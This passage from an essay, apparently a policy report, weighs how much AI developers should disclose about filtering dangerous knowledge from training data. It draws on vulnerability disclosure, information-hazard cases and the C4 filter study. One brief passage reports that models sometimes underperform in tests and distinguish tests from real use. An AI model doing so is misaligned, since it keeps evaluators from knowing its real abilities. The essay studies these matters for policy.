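Hall and colleagues also accept that AI raises transparency problems that other security-critical systems do not. Removed training data seems to be one of them. A cipher's designer can publish everything but the key because the design is harmless, but a filter on weapons knowledge removes the text that the developer wants to keep from attackers. The comparison with ciphers therefore supports openness about how a filter works much more strongly than it supports releasing the documents it removed.

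### Silence, full disclosure and coordinated disclosure

If someone who discovers a flaw in a program keeps quiet about it, the flaw remains and someone else may find it. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, researchers and hobbyists began sharing flaws through online magazines and email lists such as Bugtraq. Many of them favored full disclosure, which means telling the public everything at once. They argued that software companies ignored private reports and acted only when customers could see the problem. Critics replied that attackers could read the same lists and would strike before anyone had written a fix.

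Coordinated disclosure grew out of this quarrel. The finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, then publishes after a delay, even if the company objects. Hall and colleagues describe a broad consensus that disclosure should happen in stages and that the public should eventually be told something. People still disagree about how long the delay should be. Companies have become more welcoming of these reports, although some researchers still face legal threats for making them.

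Google's Project Zero team looks for flaws in software from Google and other companies, and generally allows 90 days for a fix. In July 2025 it began a trial in which, about a week after privately reporting a flaw, it announces which product is affected and when the deadline expires, but withholds the technical details. Other companies that build on the product then know to expect a fix. In the terms used for filters, Project Zero publishes the first level and a broad version of the second, and leaves the rest for later.

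The prospect of publication seems to make software companies fix weaknesses sooner. In 2010 Ashish Arora and colleagues reported that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. But attackers can also use the disclosure, so its overall effect depends on whether they or defenders gain more from it.

### Swire's model

The American law professor Peter Swire proposed a way of comparing the two gains in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004), which starts from a disagreement between two groups of experts. His mailing-list announcement of the article, *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (Swire, 2004), summed up their views with two clichés: computer specialists say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers and spies say that loose lips sink ships.

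In the model, disclosure helps both attackers and defenders, and it improves security when it helps defenders more. Publishing the source code of a widely used program may tell attackers little they couldn't have worked out, while letting thousands of programmers correct it. Publishing the route of a troop ship helps the enemy a great deal and hardly helps anyone else. When disclosure would help both sides a great deal, it may be best to share the information only with the defenders who need it.

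Swire then asks how long a secret will last. This depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt, whether they tell one another, and whether the defender can change the defense in the meantime. A pit hidden under leaves may catch the first intruder, but it's useless once later intruders have heard about it. Hidden software defenses have a similar weakness when attackers can test millions of identical copies. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) calls the model only semi-mathematical, because its factors are rated high or low rather than given numbers.

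For an open-weight model, these factors apply differently to the topic of a filter and the documents it removed. Attackers can question a downloaded copy as often as they like, which gradually reveals a broad topic but never the documents. The topic therefore won't stay secret for long, but the documents can stay secret for as long as the developer guards the file.

The following table compares the two effects using invented figures. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to restore what a developer removed, and 20 succeed if the developer publishes nothing. Publishing helps some of the others, but it also lets outsiders notice mistakes in the filter, which the developer then corrects.

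| Invented figures | Developer publishes topics | Developer publishes removed documents |
|---|---|---|
| Successes with no disclosure | 20 | 20 |
| Extra successes because attackers learn something | +1 | +30 |
| Successes prevented because defenders learn something | −4 | −8 |
| Successes after disclosure | 17 | 42 |

In this example, outsiders learn twice as much from the documents as from the topics, but publishing the documents more than doubles the number of successful attacks. This result depends heavily on the second row of the table. If anyone could find equally good documents in an afternoon, publishing the file might add only 2 successful attacks instead of 30. The total would then fall to 14, and publication would be the safer choice. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real filter, so we can use the model to identify what a disagreement is about, but not to settle it.

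When Swire's article appeared, Byrden (2004) objected in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security* that it treated disclosure as total, although nobody who favors disclosure wants to reveal everything. Users of Swire's model can meet this objection by assessing each level of disclosure separately, as the table does for two levels.

The security specialist Dave Aitel disputed Swire's conclusion that computer security and physical security do not necessarily differ. He argued that people notice when someone steals a chair but may not notice when someone breaks into their computer. This objection matters even more for open-weight models, because a company may notice an attack on its servers, but a developer gets no signal when a stranger retrains a downloaded copy. In Swire's account, defenders need to learn from attacks to improve, and the developer would have little chance to do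 so.

### Do attacks rise after publication?

Several studies that counted attacks before and after publication found large increases. In 2006 Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang compared secret flaws, public flaws without a patch, and patched flaws. Attacks jumped and then gradually declined when a patch revealed a previously unpublished flaw. Patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks. Attackers can learn about a flaw from its patch by comparing the old program with the new one.

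Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș found a far larger increase in 2012. They searched records from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before publication. Attacks using these flaws grew by as much as 100,000 times after publication. But attackers had already been using the flaws for about ten months on average, usually against a few chosen targets who didn't know what to look for. Publication made the danger much larger, but it also allowed people to defend against it. The study covered only flaws that attackers had already found useful, so the increase for an ordinary flaw is probably much smaller.

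Most published flaws don't seem to attract attackers. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 new flaws in 2026 by November 13, about twice the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching code with AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4 percent.

Other counts show a similar pattern. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, cites figures from Talos, Cisco's security research unit, showing that the number of published flaws rose by 105 percent in a year, while additions to the American government's list of exploited flaws rose by 37 percent. Microsoft's October release listed 1,415 flaws, one of which attackers had already exploited. As of July, attackers had exploited about 1 percent of the flaws discovered by AI, according to Poireault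 (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*.

Percentages like these can mislead. The public scoreboard Zero Day Clock does not divide exploited flaws by recorded ones, partly because more organizations may now assign the official identification numbers, known as CVE numbers, so the count of recorded flaws can grow without software becoming less safe. Lists of exploited flaws also omit many. In November 2026 researchers published more than 100 flaws in OpenEMR, a free medical records program. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reports that attackers began exploiting five of them on decoy copies set up by VulnCheck within 24 hours of the flaws receiving their CVE numbers. None of the OpenEMR flaws was on the government's list.

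The two kinds of evidence are compatible because publication can rapidly, and sometimes enormously, increase attacks on a small number of flaws while having no detectable effect on most of the others. The older studies may understate how quickly attacks now follow publication, since Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

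The 1.4 percent figure shows that attackers ignore most published flaws, perhaps because using them takes too much work. The same may be true of published filters if finding good training text is the harder part of restoring what a developer removed. But the figure doesn't estimate the chance that a published filter will help an attacker, because many of the 100,000 flaws are trivial, whereas developers filter subjects because they are dangerous.

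### The PHP leak of October 2026

A recent incident tested the timing of disclosure for PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70 percent of websites. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language, had found one serious flaw in 2024 but stalled for months. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers had found several worrying bugs that year, which weren't fixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026, another group of researchers developed working attacks with help from AI.

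The PHP team then followed the usual procedure for coordinated disclosure. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) dates the private report to August 27 and the public fixes to October 21. The plan was an embargo, in which everyone who knew would keep silent while the largest web hosts were protected first.

The embargo broke the day before the fixes came out. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a user of the forum Hacker News posted the flaws' official numbers, their severity and the affected versions of PHP. The user later said this was an accident (Tom's Hardware, *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*). The post soon disappeared, but screenshots spread, and a security company publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. Daubois writes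 that the PHP team moved the release forward by a day in response, although Poireault gives October 21 as the date originally planned.

The foundation also accused Chainguard, a software company, of breaking the embargo by shipping the fixes early (Gooding, 2026, *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*). Chainguard's chief executive defended the early release by pointing to reports that attacks had already begun. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, found those reports unconvincing. Every participant in an embargo has to guess whether attackers already know about the weakness, and a single participant who guesses wrongly can expose everyone else.

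Some attackers may already have known about the flaws. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to October 17, three days before the forum post. Amazon also detected attacks before the embargo ended. Whittaker suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently. Mass activity began only after the patches came out, much as Arora and colleagues would have predicted.

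Very little of that activity succeeded at first. By October 28, GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks, had recorded about 209,000 attempts but only two successes against its own deliberately vulnerable machines (*PHP2SHELL Activity 2026*, 2026). A day later, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) put the company's count of successes at six or more and described a more serious campaign. Attackers had broken into 24 firewalls, devices that guard the edge of a network, mostly on October 23 and 24. Two of the firewalls appeared to belong to an organization with ties to the American government. *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reported on October 30 that no website running the publishing software WordPress had been breached, although more than 22 million PHP installations were potentially at risk.

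Whittaker concluded that coordinated disclosure had worked and that everyone had also been lucky, because the flaws were hard to exploit. In December people were still arguing over whether the industry had overreacted, which is the question behind *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026). We can't tell from this case how much of the outcome was due to good procedure and how much to luck. It is also little evidence of what would have happened if the leak had come in early September, when no fix existed, because the actual leak came one day before the fixes.

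It does offer some evidence about partial information. The forum post revealed that flaws existed and which software they affected, which is roughly what disclosing a filter's first two levels would reveal. Most attackers who tried to use the flaws failed because they had no working method. The group that attacked the firewalls had apparently built its own tool for that product. At least in the first week, knowing where to look was much less useful than having the skill to exploit the flaws.

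Defenders didn't benefit much from the partial information either. Daubois found that the rumors were right about the severity and wrong about most of the details. The most popular advice applied to only one of the two flaws, and none of the articles Daubois read mentioned the temporary measure that the PHP team put first. People learned from the vague warning that they should prepare, which was valuable, but they needed the full announcement to know what to do. Developers who name only a filter's topic may leave outside researchers in a similar position.

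### When the holder doesn't want the fix

The PHP team had a fix eight weeks after the private report, and website owners had a reason to install it. In 2020, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued that AI researchers had borrowed ideas about openness from computer security without checking whether similar conditions held in AI. Their paper, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, lists the factors that determine whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more.

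How much publishing a weakness helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can understand and use it. How much it helps defenders depends mainly on how much effort they will put into finding a solution, whether a good one exists, and how easily it can spread. Software flaws usually have good solutions that spread easily, because a company can write a patch and send it to millions of computers. Misuse of AI is often harder to fix because it works on people and institutions. For example, if a program can write convincing lies, nobody can send out a patch that makes readers harder to fool.

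Shevlane and Dafoe argued that whether publishing helps defenders more than attackers varies from field to field, and that nobody should assume it does in AI just because it often does in software. They recommended also learning from other fields that handle dangerous knowledge. They did not conclude that AI researchers should keep their work secret.

The difference is especially clear for open-weight models. A developer that discovers a gap in its filter can train a new model, but the old weights remain in circulation. Plenty of software also goes unpatched for years, but the owner of a vulnerable website wants the patch because they are a potential victim, while the person holding a flawed model may be an attacker with good reason to keep the old copy.

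If three quarters of attackers in the invented example keep using the old model, defenders get only a quarter of the benefit they had before. Publishing the topics now prevents one success and adds one, so the total is 20, the same as when the developer publishes nothing. Publishing the documents raises the total to 48. The developer has disclosed the same information as before, and the results are worse only because its corrections reach fewer of the models that attackers use.

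Timing can restore some of the advantage. A developer gains most from letting outsiders look before the weights are public, when a reported gap can still be fixed, perhaps by giving selected people more detail than the public gets. After release, other defenders may still be able to act. If testers find that a model can attack a certain kind of software, its makers can strengthen it. Defenders have fewer options against many weapons, which may be a reason to treat hacking filters and weapons filters differently.

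### A protection or a flaw?

Someone who favors openness can reply that describing a filter is not comparable to publishing a software flaw, because the description tells attackers about a protection that is already working rather than a way in, and there is nothing to patch. On this view, Shevlane and Dafoe's worry about slow or missing fixes doesn't apply. The better guide is Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a sound protection should still work when attackers know how it is designed.

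This reply is largely right about broad topics. Saying that a model never learned about nerve agents doesn't give anyone access to that knowledge, and it may even persuade some people to look elsewhere. The reply is weaker for detailed criteria, because a precise rule for recognizing dangerous text also describes the dangerous subject. Even if the developer's own model is safe, that description could help someone who is using a different model, or no model at all.

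The reply also leaves out what a filter misses. A developer that reports what its filter removed is describing a protection, but if it also reports that some of the subject got through, it reveals a weakness that nobody can repair in copies of the model that people have already downloaded. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, it described the security material it had removed, but it also published the score of 81 percent, which showed how much hacking ability remained in the weights it was about to release.

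Publishing a filter's tools would reveal both what it catches and what it misses. For example, readers of a word list can see which terms it includes and think of others that it doesn't. Before the model is released, a list of missing terms helps the developer fix the filter. After release, the developer can use that list only to improve the next model, while attackers can use it to learn what the current one may still know.

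## What happened when lists of dangerous or banned material became public?

Publishing lists of banned material has sometimes drawn people to that material. Most of the evidence concerns lists that identified specific material by web address or title, which reveals much more than a developer does by naming a filtered topic. The best-known case in which a topic alone seems to have guided would-be attackers is a 1999 al-Qaeda memo, but other evidence about the group makes the memo hard to interpret.

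### Data, ideas and attention

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) sorted the risks of true information partly by what people share. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the blueprint of a nuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. The idea of using fission to make a bomb may be enough to guide a well-prepared team, and sometimes just learning that someone else has succeeded helps. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to an especially potent idea or piece of data, even one that is already public.

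According to Bostrom, repeating public information can do harm because an adversary has to search among countless ways to hurt people for one that works, and a warning shortens that search. Defenders' conclusions become more useful to an enemy as defenders get better at concentrating on their worst weaknesses.

The documents a filter removes are a data hazard, and the name of an obscure technique could be an idea hazard. A phrase like "biological weapons" is at most an attention hazard, since everyone has heard of them.

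Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress a subject often backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt may conclude that the subject is valuable. He cites *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Similarly, a developer that conspicuously refused to name its filtered topics might attract more interest than one that named them plainly. But Bostrom catalogs these harms without settling how common or serious they are, so a developer can't use his paper to determine whether naming the topics or refusing to name them is riskier.

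### The al-Qaeda memo

In late 2001 Alan Cullison, a reporter for *The Wall Street Journal*, bought two computers in Kabul from a man who described them as loot from the office of Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. The newspaper said American officials had confirmed that the files were authentic, according to Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*.

One file was a message to Atif from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, dated April 15, 1999. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes it at length. Al-Zawahiri had been reading about chemical and biological weapons, and wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed them only after "the enemy drew our attention to them" with frequent warnings about how easy they were to make. Al-Qa`ida started a small program the next month, with a budget of a few thousand dollars.

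He may have been thinking of William Cohen, the American defense secretary, who in 1997 held up a bag of sugar on television to show how small an amount of anthrax could devastate Washington. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) write in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda's program. They also describe how Japan began developing biological weapons after Western powers publicly renounced them in the Geneva protocols, because Japan concluded that those powers thought the weapons useful. A public prohibition resembles a list of filtered topics more closely than a television appearance does.

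Other evidence suggests that al-Qaeda's interest did not depend on American warnings. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced that interest to 1995, when the cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. The group's structure from the early 1990s already included a committee for weapons of mass destruction, and bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty in 1998, a year before the memo. Harmouch (2026) likewise attributes the work to a longstanding ambition. The accounts are compatible if al-Qaeda was already looking for ways to kill on a large scale and American warnings directed that search toward germs in particular, which is how an attention hazard works.

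The memo is good evidence of how one leader explained the group's interest to a colleague, but it doesn't show what al-Qaeda would have done without the warnings. It also can't show how often warnings have such an effect, because it came to light only through a chance sale, and a group that ignored the same warnings would have had no reason to write such a memo.

Al-Zawahiri wrote that the fastest way to advance the program was to find a specialist. The first specialist failed to obtain the germ, complained about money and lost the job in 2000. A second took over, but al-Qaeda abandoned the laboratory when American-led forces entered Afghanistan in 2001. The warnings may have given al-Qaeda a target, but it still lacked materials and enough skill. A better-equipped group might have done more with the same warnings.

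### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams of scientists, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, showed that the bird flu virus H5N1 could gain the ability to spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. The virus rarely infected humans, but it had killed about 60 percent of those known to have caught it. When the teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, the American government asked an expert panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), for advice. The board had no legal authority over publication, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out.

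In December 2011 the board advised the journals to print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and details that would let someone repeat the work. For a filter, the rough equivalent would be announcing the topic and withholding the documents. In a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the members said they had been unanimous, called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences, and judged that full publication would do more harm than good. Butler and Ledford report in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that the members also feared the details would lead more laboratories to work on such viruses, making an accident more likely, which suggests that publication can create an attention hazard among well-meaning people too.

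The plan depended on getting the full papers to scientists who needed them, and the American government began working on a way to do so. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 participants to Geneva, where they read both the full and the shortened versions. They agreed that publishing shortened papers wasn't viable, because nobody had a practical way to choose recipients of the full papers across many countries and keep the details confidential afterward. Some participants added that knowledgeable scientists could easily work out what was missing, because the teams had used familiar methods.

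The board met again in March to consider revised papers. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's in full and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after further corrections, according to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and the findings could help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. They also thought withholding the findings could damage the international cooperation that pandemic preparation depends on. The minority thought Fouchier's paper did enable misuse and its benefits would come slowly, because existing surveillance was poorly equipped to use the findings. The government accepted the majority's advice in April.

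The board changed its mind because the papers had changed and members had seen new evidence that was not public, so its reversal doesn't prove that withholding details fails. Members who voted to publish still wanted a secure way to share sensitive findings with selected people. Nobody had built one before it was needed, and the Geneva group thought it unfeasible to build one quickly. An AI developer is in a better position, because it chooses what to filter before training begins and can decide who will see the details long before it announces a model.

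Lewis and colleagues think imposing secrecy late is especially risky, because a public dispute over whether to release something draws attention to it and shows bad actors what experts fear. Fouchier presented the work at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the board gave its advice.

They also describe a case from 2013 in which secrecy made it hard for outsiders to judge whether a reported danger was real. Researchers who believed they had found a new type of botulinum toxin published the discovery but withheld the genetic sequence, because no antitoxin seemed to work against the toxin. As a result, fewer groups could look for a treatment. When other laboratories received samples, their results contradicted the original findings, including the claim about antitoxins.

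### Lists of web addresses

In March 2009 a whistle-blowing website published what it presented as the Australian media regulator's secret list of banned web pages. The government was then proposing to make internet providers block everything on the official list. *Australian Internet 'blacklist' prompts concern* (Gelineau, 2009) reports that many of the roughly 2,400 leaked addresses were clearly for child abuse material, but that the list also included a dentist's office, a kennel and a consultant to school cafeterias. The regulator, whose own list had about 1,000 entries on the same date, denied that the leaked list was its own but acknowledged that the two overlapped. A manager at the dentist's office told the reporter that the regulator had confirmed the office's site was on the official list. Hackers had briefly redirected the site's visitors to an adult site more than a year earlier.

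The leak exposed mistakes that the affected businesses could hardly have discovered otherwise, but it also gave everyone who read it a directory of illegal material. Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Answering a few questions about the leaked blacklist* argued that such a leak was inevitable once every internet provider had a copy. The civil liberties group also noted that anyone who shared the list, even to criticize it, might be prosecuted. The public therefore couldn't safely check the entries that mattered most, which made full addresses a poor way to hold the regulator to account. Nobody seems to have measured how many people used the leak to find illegal material.

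Lumen is a research archive that collects requests to remove material from the web. In the summer of 2019 it held about twelve million notices covering nearly four billion addresses, according to Lumen's *Researchers*. The archive can help expose abuse of the removal process. The Berkman Klein Center's *Lumen database enables Wall Street Journal investigation* (2020) describes how journalists used it to uncover false removal claims sent to Google. In 2021 the journalist Aroon Deep used it to show that the Indian government had asked for the removal of hundreds of tweets critical of its handling of COVID-19, according to Harvard Law School's *Shine On*. But readers can also use a notice about a pirated film to find the film.

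Lumen (2019) announced in May 2019 that it would show less of each notice to visitors who were not logged in. It now generally shortens web addresses in public copies of copyright notices to the name of the website. Ordinary visitors can open one full notice a day for each email address they give, while approved researchers can see more. For sites likely to carry defamation or intimate images posted without consent, Lumen may show full web addresses only to its affiliated researchers.

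Hacking But Legal's *Lumen’s Quiet Veto on DMCA Abuse Investigations* criticizes these limits and cites an earlier warning that they obstruct legitimate research. It also reports that Lumen's project manager attributed the limits to concern that people were using the archive as a directory of infringing links. Lumen maintains that notices are "meaningless" for public scrutiny if nobody can see what material they concern. It has therefore kept the details and varied who can see them, an arrangement known as staged access.

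LAION had to tell others to delete illegal items without identifying those items. The organization publishes a dataset of web links to captioned images, which developers use to train image generators. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that some of the links led to suspected child abuse images. Child protection organizations gave LAION hashes, which are short codes that let a computer recognize a known file or link without containing it. LAION used these codes to remove 2,236 links, many of them probably dead, and released a cleaned dataset in August 2024.

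Many people already had copies of the old version. LAION suggested that they compare their copies with the cleaned version and delete any entries missing from it, and it described the results of such a comparison as safe to use. One likely reason is that the 2,236 links are hidden among more than 300 million differences. The original had more than 5.85 billion entries, by LAION's count, and the new version has about 5.53 billion.

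Developers could similarly share hashes to help one another remove identical documents without exchanging the text. This would work less well for dangerous knowledge than for known images, because people can explain the same fact in many ways, and a hash that matches only identical text won't match a paraphrase.

### Do bans make people read banned books?

Studies of library loans provide better measurements than any of these cases. Sabari Rajan Karmegam and colleagues studied borrowing after high-profile book bans in the United States. Their data covered 38 states (George Mason University, *Book bans are not what they seem*, 2025) and included 468 titles (Library Journal, *Book Bans in American Libraries*). Loans of the 25 most-banned books rose by an average of 12 percent.

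Borrowing changes for many reasons, so the researchers compared the change in loans of each banned book with the change for similar books that nobody had banned. Suppose monthly loans of a banned novel rose from 100 to 117, while loans of similar novels rose from 100 to 105. The researchers would attribute only 12 of the 17 extra loans to the ban. Bans also came at different times, so a single unrelated event is less likely to explain the result. Borrowing increased even in states without bans, where people could have learned of the books only through the wider publicity.

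The effect is real but modest, and it may be larger than for most bans because the most-banned books are also among the most discussed. A title that one school district quietly removes might gain no readers. The study also measured interest in books that most people could legally borrow with very little effort. People who borrow a controversial novel out of curiosity are very different from people who would spend months acquiring a weapon.

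### A list of topics is not a list of addresses

The public information brought readers much closer to obtaining the material in some cases than in others. The table matches each case to the most similar of the five levels of disclosure for a filter.

| What became public | Could readers go straight to the material? | Closest level for a filter |
|---|---|---|
| American warnings about germ weapons | No | Topics |
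| The bird flu findings without methods, as first proposed | No, though experts might have filled the gaps | Topics |
| The leaked Australian list | Yes | Removed documents |
| Lumen's shortened notices | Only to the right website | Between topics and documents |
| Titles of banned books | Yes, through a library or bookshop | Removed documents |

Cases at the fifth level therefore provide the clearest evidence that a list can lead people to forbidden material. A reader with a web address can open the page directly, and a reader with a title can ask a librarian for it. Someone who knows only a filter's topic still has to find suitable text, so the 12 percent figure can't be applied to that case. It probably overstates how strongly a topic name would attract people, though even a tiny increase could matter if it included one capable attacker.

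Lewis and colleagues suggest a more useful approach, which is to consider who the likely attackers are. If they are few and sophisticated, defenders can share easily discovered information widely, because those attackers probably have it already. If they are many and unsophisticated, publicizing even an easily discovered idea can be risky, because many of them might never have found it alone. Naming broad weapons categories seems fairly safe in either case, but naming an obscure technique does not.

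Unlike an ordinary public warning, such as a politician's speech about a weapon, a filter's topic list could suggest to an attacker that useful text on the subject exists. A developer who removes a subject from training data implies that a model might have learned something dangerous from the available text. This hint is weak when the filter is broad, because a cautious developer also removes a lot of harmless text.

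Since Al-Zawahiri wrote in 1999, governments, journalists and AI companies have warned about biological weapons so often that one more mention can hardly introduce anyone to the subject. Bostrom would reply that repetition can still make an idea more prominent. If so, the risk depends on how prominently a developer publicizes the information as well as on what it discloses. A topic named in a model's technical documentation should attract less attention than the same topic in the headline of a product launch.

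## What is lost when a filter is kept secret?

When a filter is kept secret, people outside the company can't find its mistakes or check whether it works. Secrecy also slows research, and it may leave users unaware of what a model doesn't know. A developer can repair some of these losses easily. For example, naming the removed topics is enough to warn most users. But finding a filter's mistakes usually requires its tools, and publishing those could also save an attacker a lot of work.

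### Mistakes in the filter

The clearest evidence comes from a filter unrelated to weapons. Google researchers built C4, a widely used collection of web text, from an April 2019 copy of the public web. One of their filters removed every page containing any word on a public list of obscene and offensive terms, including "sex". The list was originally meant to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words as people typed.

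*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the word list. The list had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8 percent, but those pages contained 21 percent of the text. They were much longer than average, probably because a long page on any subject is more likely to include a listed word.

The team sorted a sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 groups with similar vocabulary. Only 16 of the groups, containing 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, health, law or politics. The filter was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. The researchers read a small sample of these pages and found nothing offensive or sexual in 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay".

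They also used software to estimate which variety of English each page most resembled.

| Variety of English | Share of pages that the word list removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The software was trained on tweets, and it classified the language of a page, not the identity of its author. Informal writing may explain some of the difference, since it looks more like a tweet and probably contains more swearing in any dialect. But the highest rate is nearly seven times the lowest, and a statement that the filter removed offensive language would not have revealed a gap that large.

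Such a statement discloses only the topic. Disclosing the criterion, that a single listed word was enough to remove a page, might have made a careful reader suspicious. To measure the problem, Dodge and colleagues needed the word list itself, the rest of Google's procedure and the original web text. They therefore needed at least the fourth level of disclosure, the tools. Google didn't have to release the removed pages, because the researchers could work out which they were. This is a serious drawback for a filter on weapons, because publishing the tools can come close to publishing the removed documents if the original text is public.

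A developer could instead make the same comparison itself and publish only the percentages. Outsiders would learn about the mistakes the developer had looked for, but not about any others. A weapons filter would probably make different mistakes from C4's, such as removing research on vaccines or the history of a war. The people best placed to notice them may work in fields the developer never consulted.

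### Claims about the filter

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, it published a result that others couldn't check. AsiaOne and Constantin both reported that no one outside the company had verified its figures. Maier welcomed the comparison between the filtered and unfiltered versions but noted that it relied on an internal test. He added that Moonshot had chosen the conditions for the other scores it published, and called them "a vendor's best presentation".

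Some of the company's claims are much easier to check than others.

| Claim | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|
| The released model succeeds on 81 percent of the hacking tasks | The model and the test |
| Without the removal it would have succeeded on 90.5 percent | The unfiltered version as well |
| Moonshot removed security material from training | The training data, or records of how Moonshot prepared it |

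These reports appeared before Moonshot released the weights in early November, as TechNode reported. Outsiders can now test the model itself, with a different test if Moonshot keeps its own private. The British and American institutes that assessed its predecessor, K3, used ExploitBench, according to NIST. In that test, a model has to turn a known flaw into a working attack.

Even when testers can measure an ability directly, it matters whether the company really filtered its data, because a low score can have several causes. The model may never have learned the subject, or its developer may have suppressed the knowledge afterward, in which case a little further training can often bring it back. Bengio and colleagues add that models sometimes perform worse in tests than elsewhere, and that they now more often distinguish a test from real use. If auditors could confirm that the dangerous text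 was never in the training data, they would have evidence that didn't depend on how the model behaved in a test.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that evaluators rarely, if ever, receive a model's training data or even basic documentation of its training, although developers acknowledge that this information matters for their own confidence in their safeguards. Bengio and colleagues find that missing information about training data makes it harder for researchers and auditors to assess how the data affects a model's safety.

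Developers have to disclose at least the filtered topics for outsiders to know which of the model's capabilities to test. Checking the filter requires the tools and some access to the data, since a company could publish a convincing word list it never used. But an auditor could do this checking privately, so the need for verification is a good reason to show the tools to an auditor and a weaker reason to publish them.

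### Research on filtering

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues argued that filtering had gone unstudied for so long because most of those willing to publish such research, such as universities and nonprofits, couldn't afford to train language models from scratch. Companies had the money and expertise, but also commercial and legal reasons to keep the details to themselves.

The *Deep Ignorance* paper shows how other researchers can use a fuller account. Maiwald and colleagues used its description of the attacks to estimate the cost of one. Marosi and Antal used its figures to point out how little text the attackers used compared with pretraining. Both calculations made filtering look less secure than the original results suggested. Nobody can do similar calculations for Kimi K3.1 Pro, because Moonshot apparently published no amounts.

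The released *Deep Ignorance* models also allow new experiments, since they differ only in their training data. O'Brien and colleagues suggested using them to compare filtering with unlearning, and to study how a model's knowledge develops during training. Researchers do seem to use such material when it is released. Hugging Face's 2023 policy memo *Training Data Transparency in AI* credits the Pile, an open collection of text that EleutherAI released earlier, with supporting much of the recent research on large language models.

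Despite this secrecy, several teams published experiments on filtering in 2026, using models they had trained themselves. The largest language models in that work had about seven billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, about 400 times as many. Outsiders can only guess whether filters have the same effect in models of that size. Companies that train such models may know, but they have published little about it.

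Other developers could learn something useful from a company's criteria, especially if it also published how much it removed and how the filter affected the model. Knowing only the topic wouldn't help them understand why one filter worked and another failed, so repairing this loss would take at least the third level, publishing the criteria. Researchers need the tools to repeat an experiment exactly, but they can often study a harmless subject instead, and a team can publish its tools for that with little risk.

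### Users who don't know what is missing

Filters can also affect people who have good reasons to ask about a dangerous subject. Suppose a doctor asks a hospital's AI model how to treat a patient who has inhaled a nerve agent. A filter aimed at chemical weapons might have removed some of the medical literature on treatment too. The model may still give a fluent answer based on material about other poisons, and the doctor would have no particular reason to distrust it.

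Users can't count on a model to admit such gaps. In Moonshot's internal test of factual accuracy, 8.3 percent of K3.1 Pro's claims were false, down from 23.4 percent for K3. Maier notes that the company used deliberately difficult prompts, so the everyday rate is probably lower. But questions about a subject removed from the training data are likely to be difficult for the model too.

There is little direct evidence that safety filters have harmed legitimate users. Dodge and colleagues expected models trained on C4 to perform poorly on text by and about minorities, but they studied the data and did not test this. O'Brien and colleagues found almost no loss of general ability in their filtered models, but a model can do well on the broad tests they used while lacking something a small group of specialists needs. The repeated suppression that Glarou and Jaggi tested did reduce their models'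 knowledge of biology, the field closest to the one they removed.

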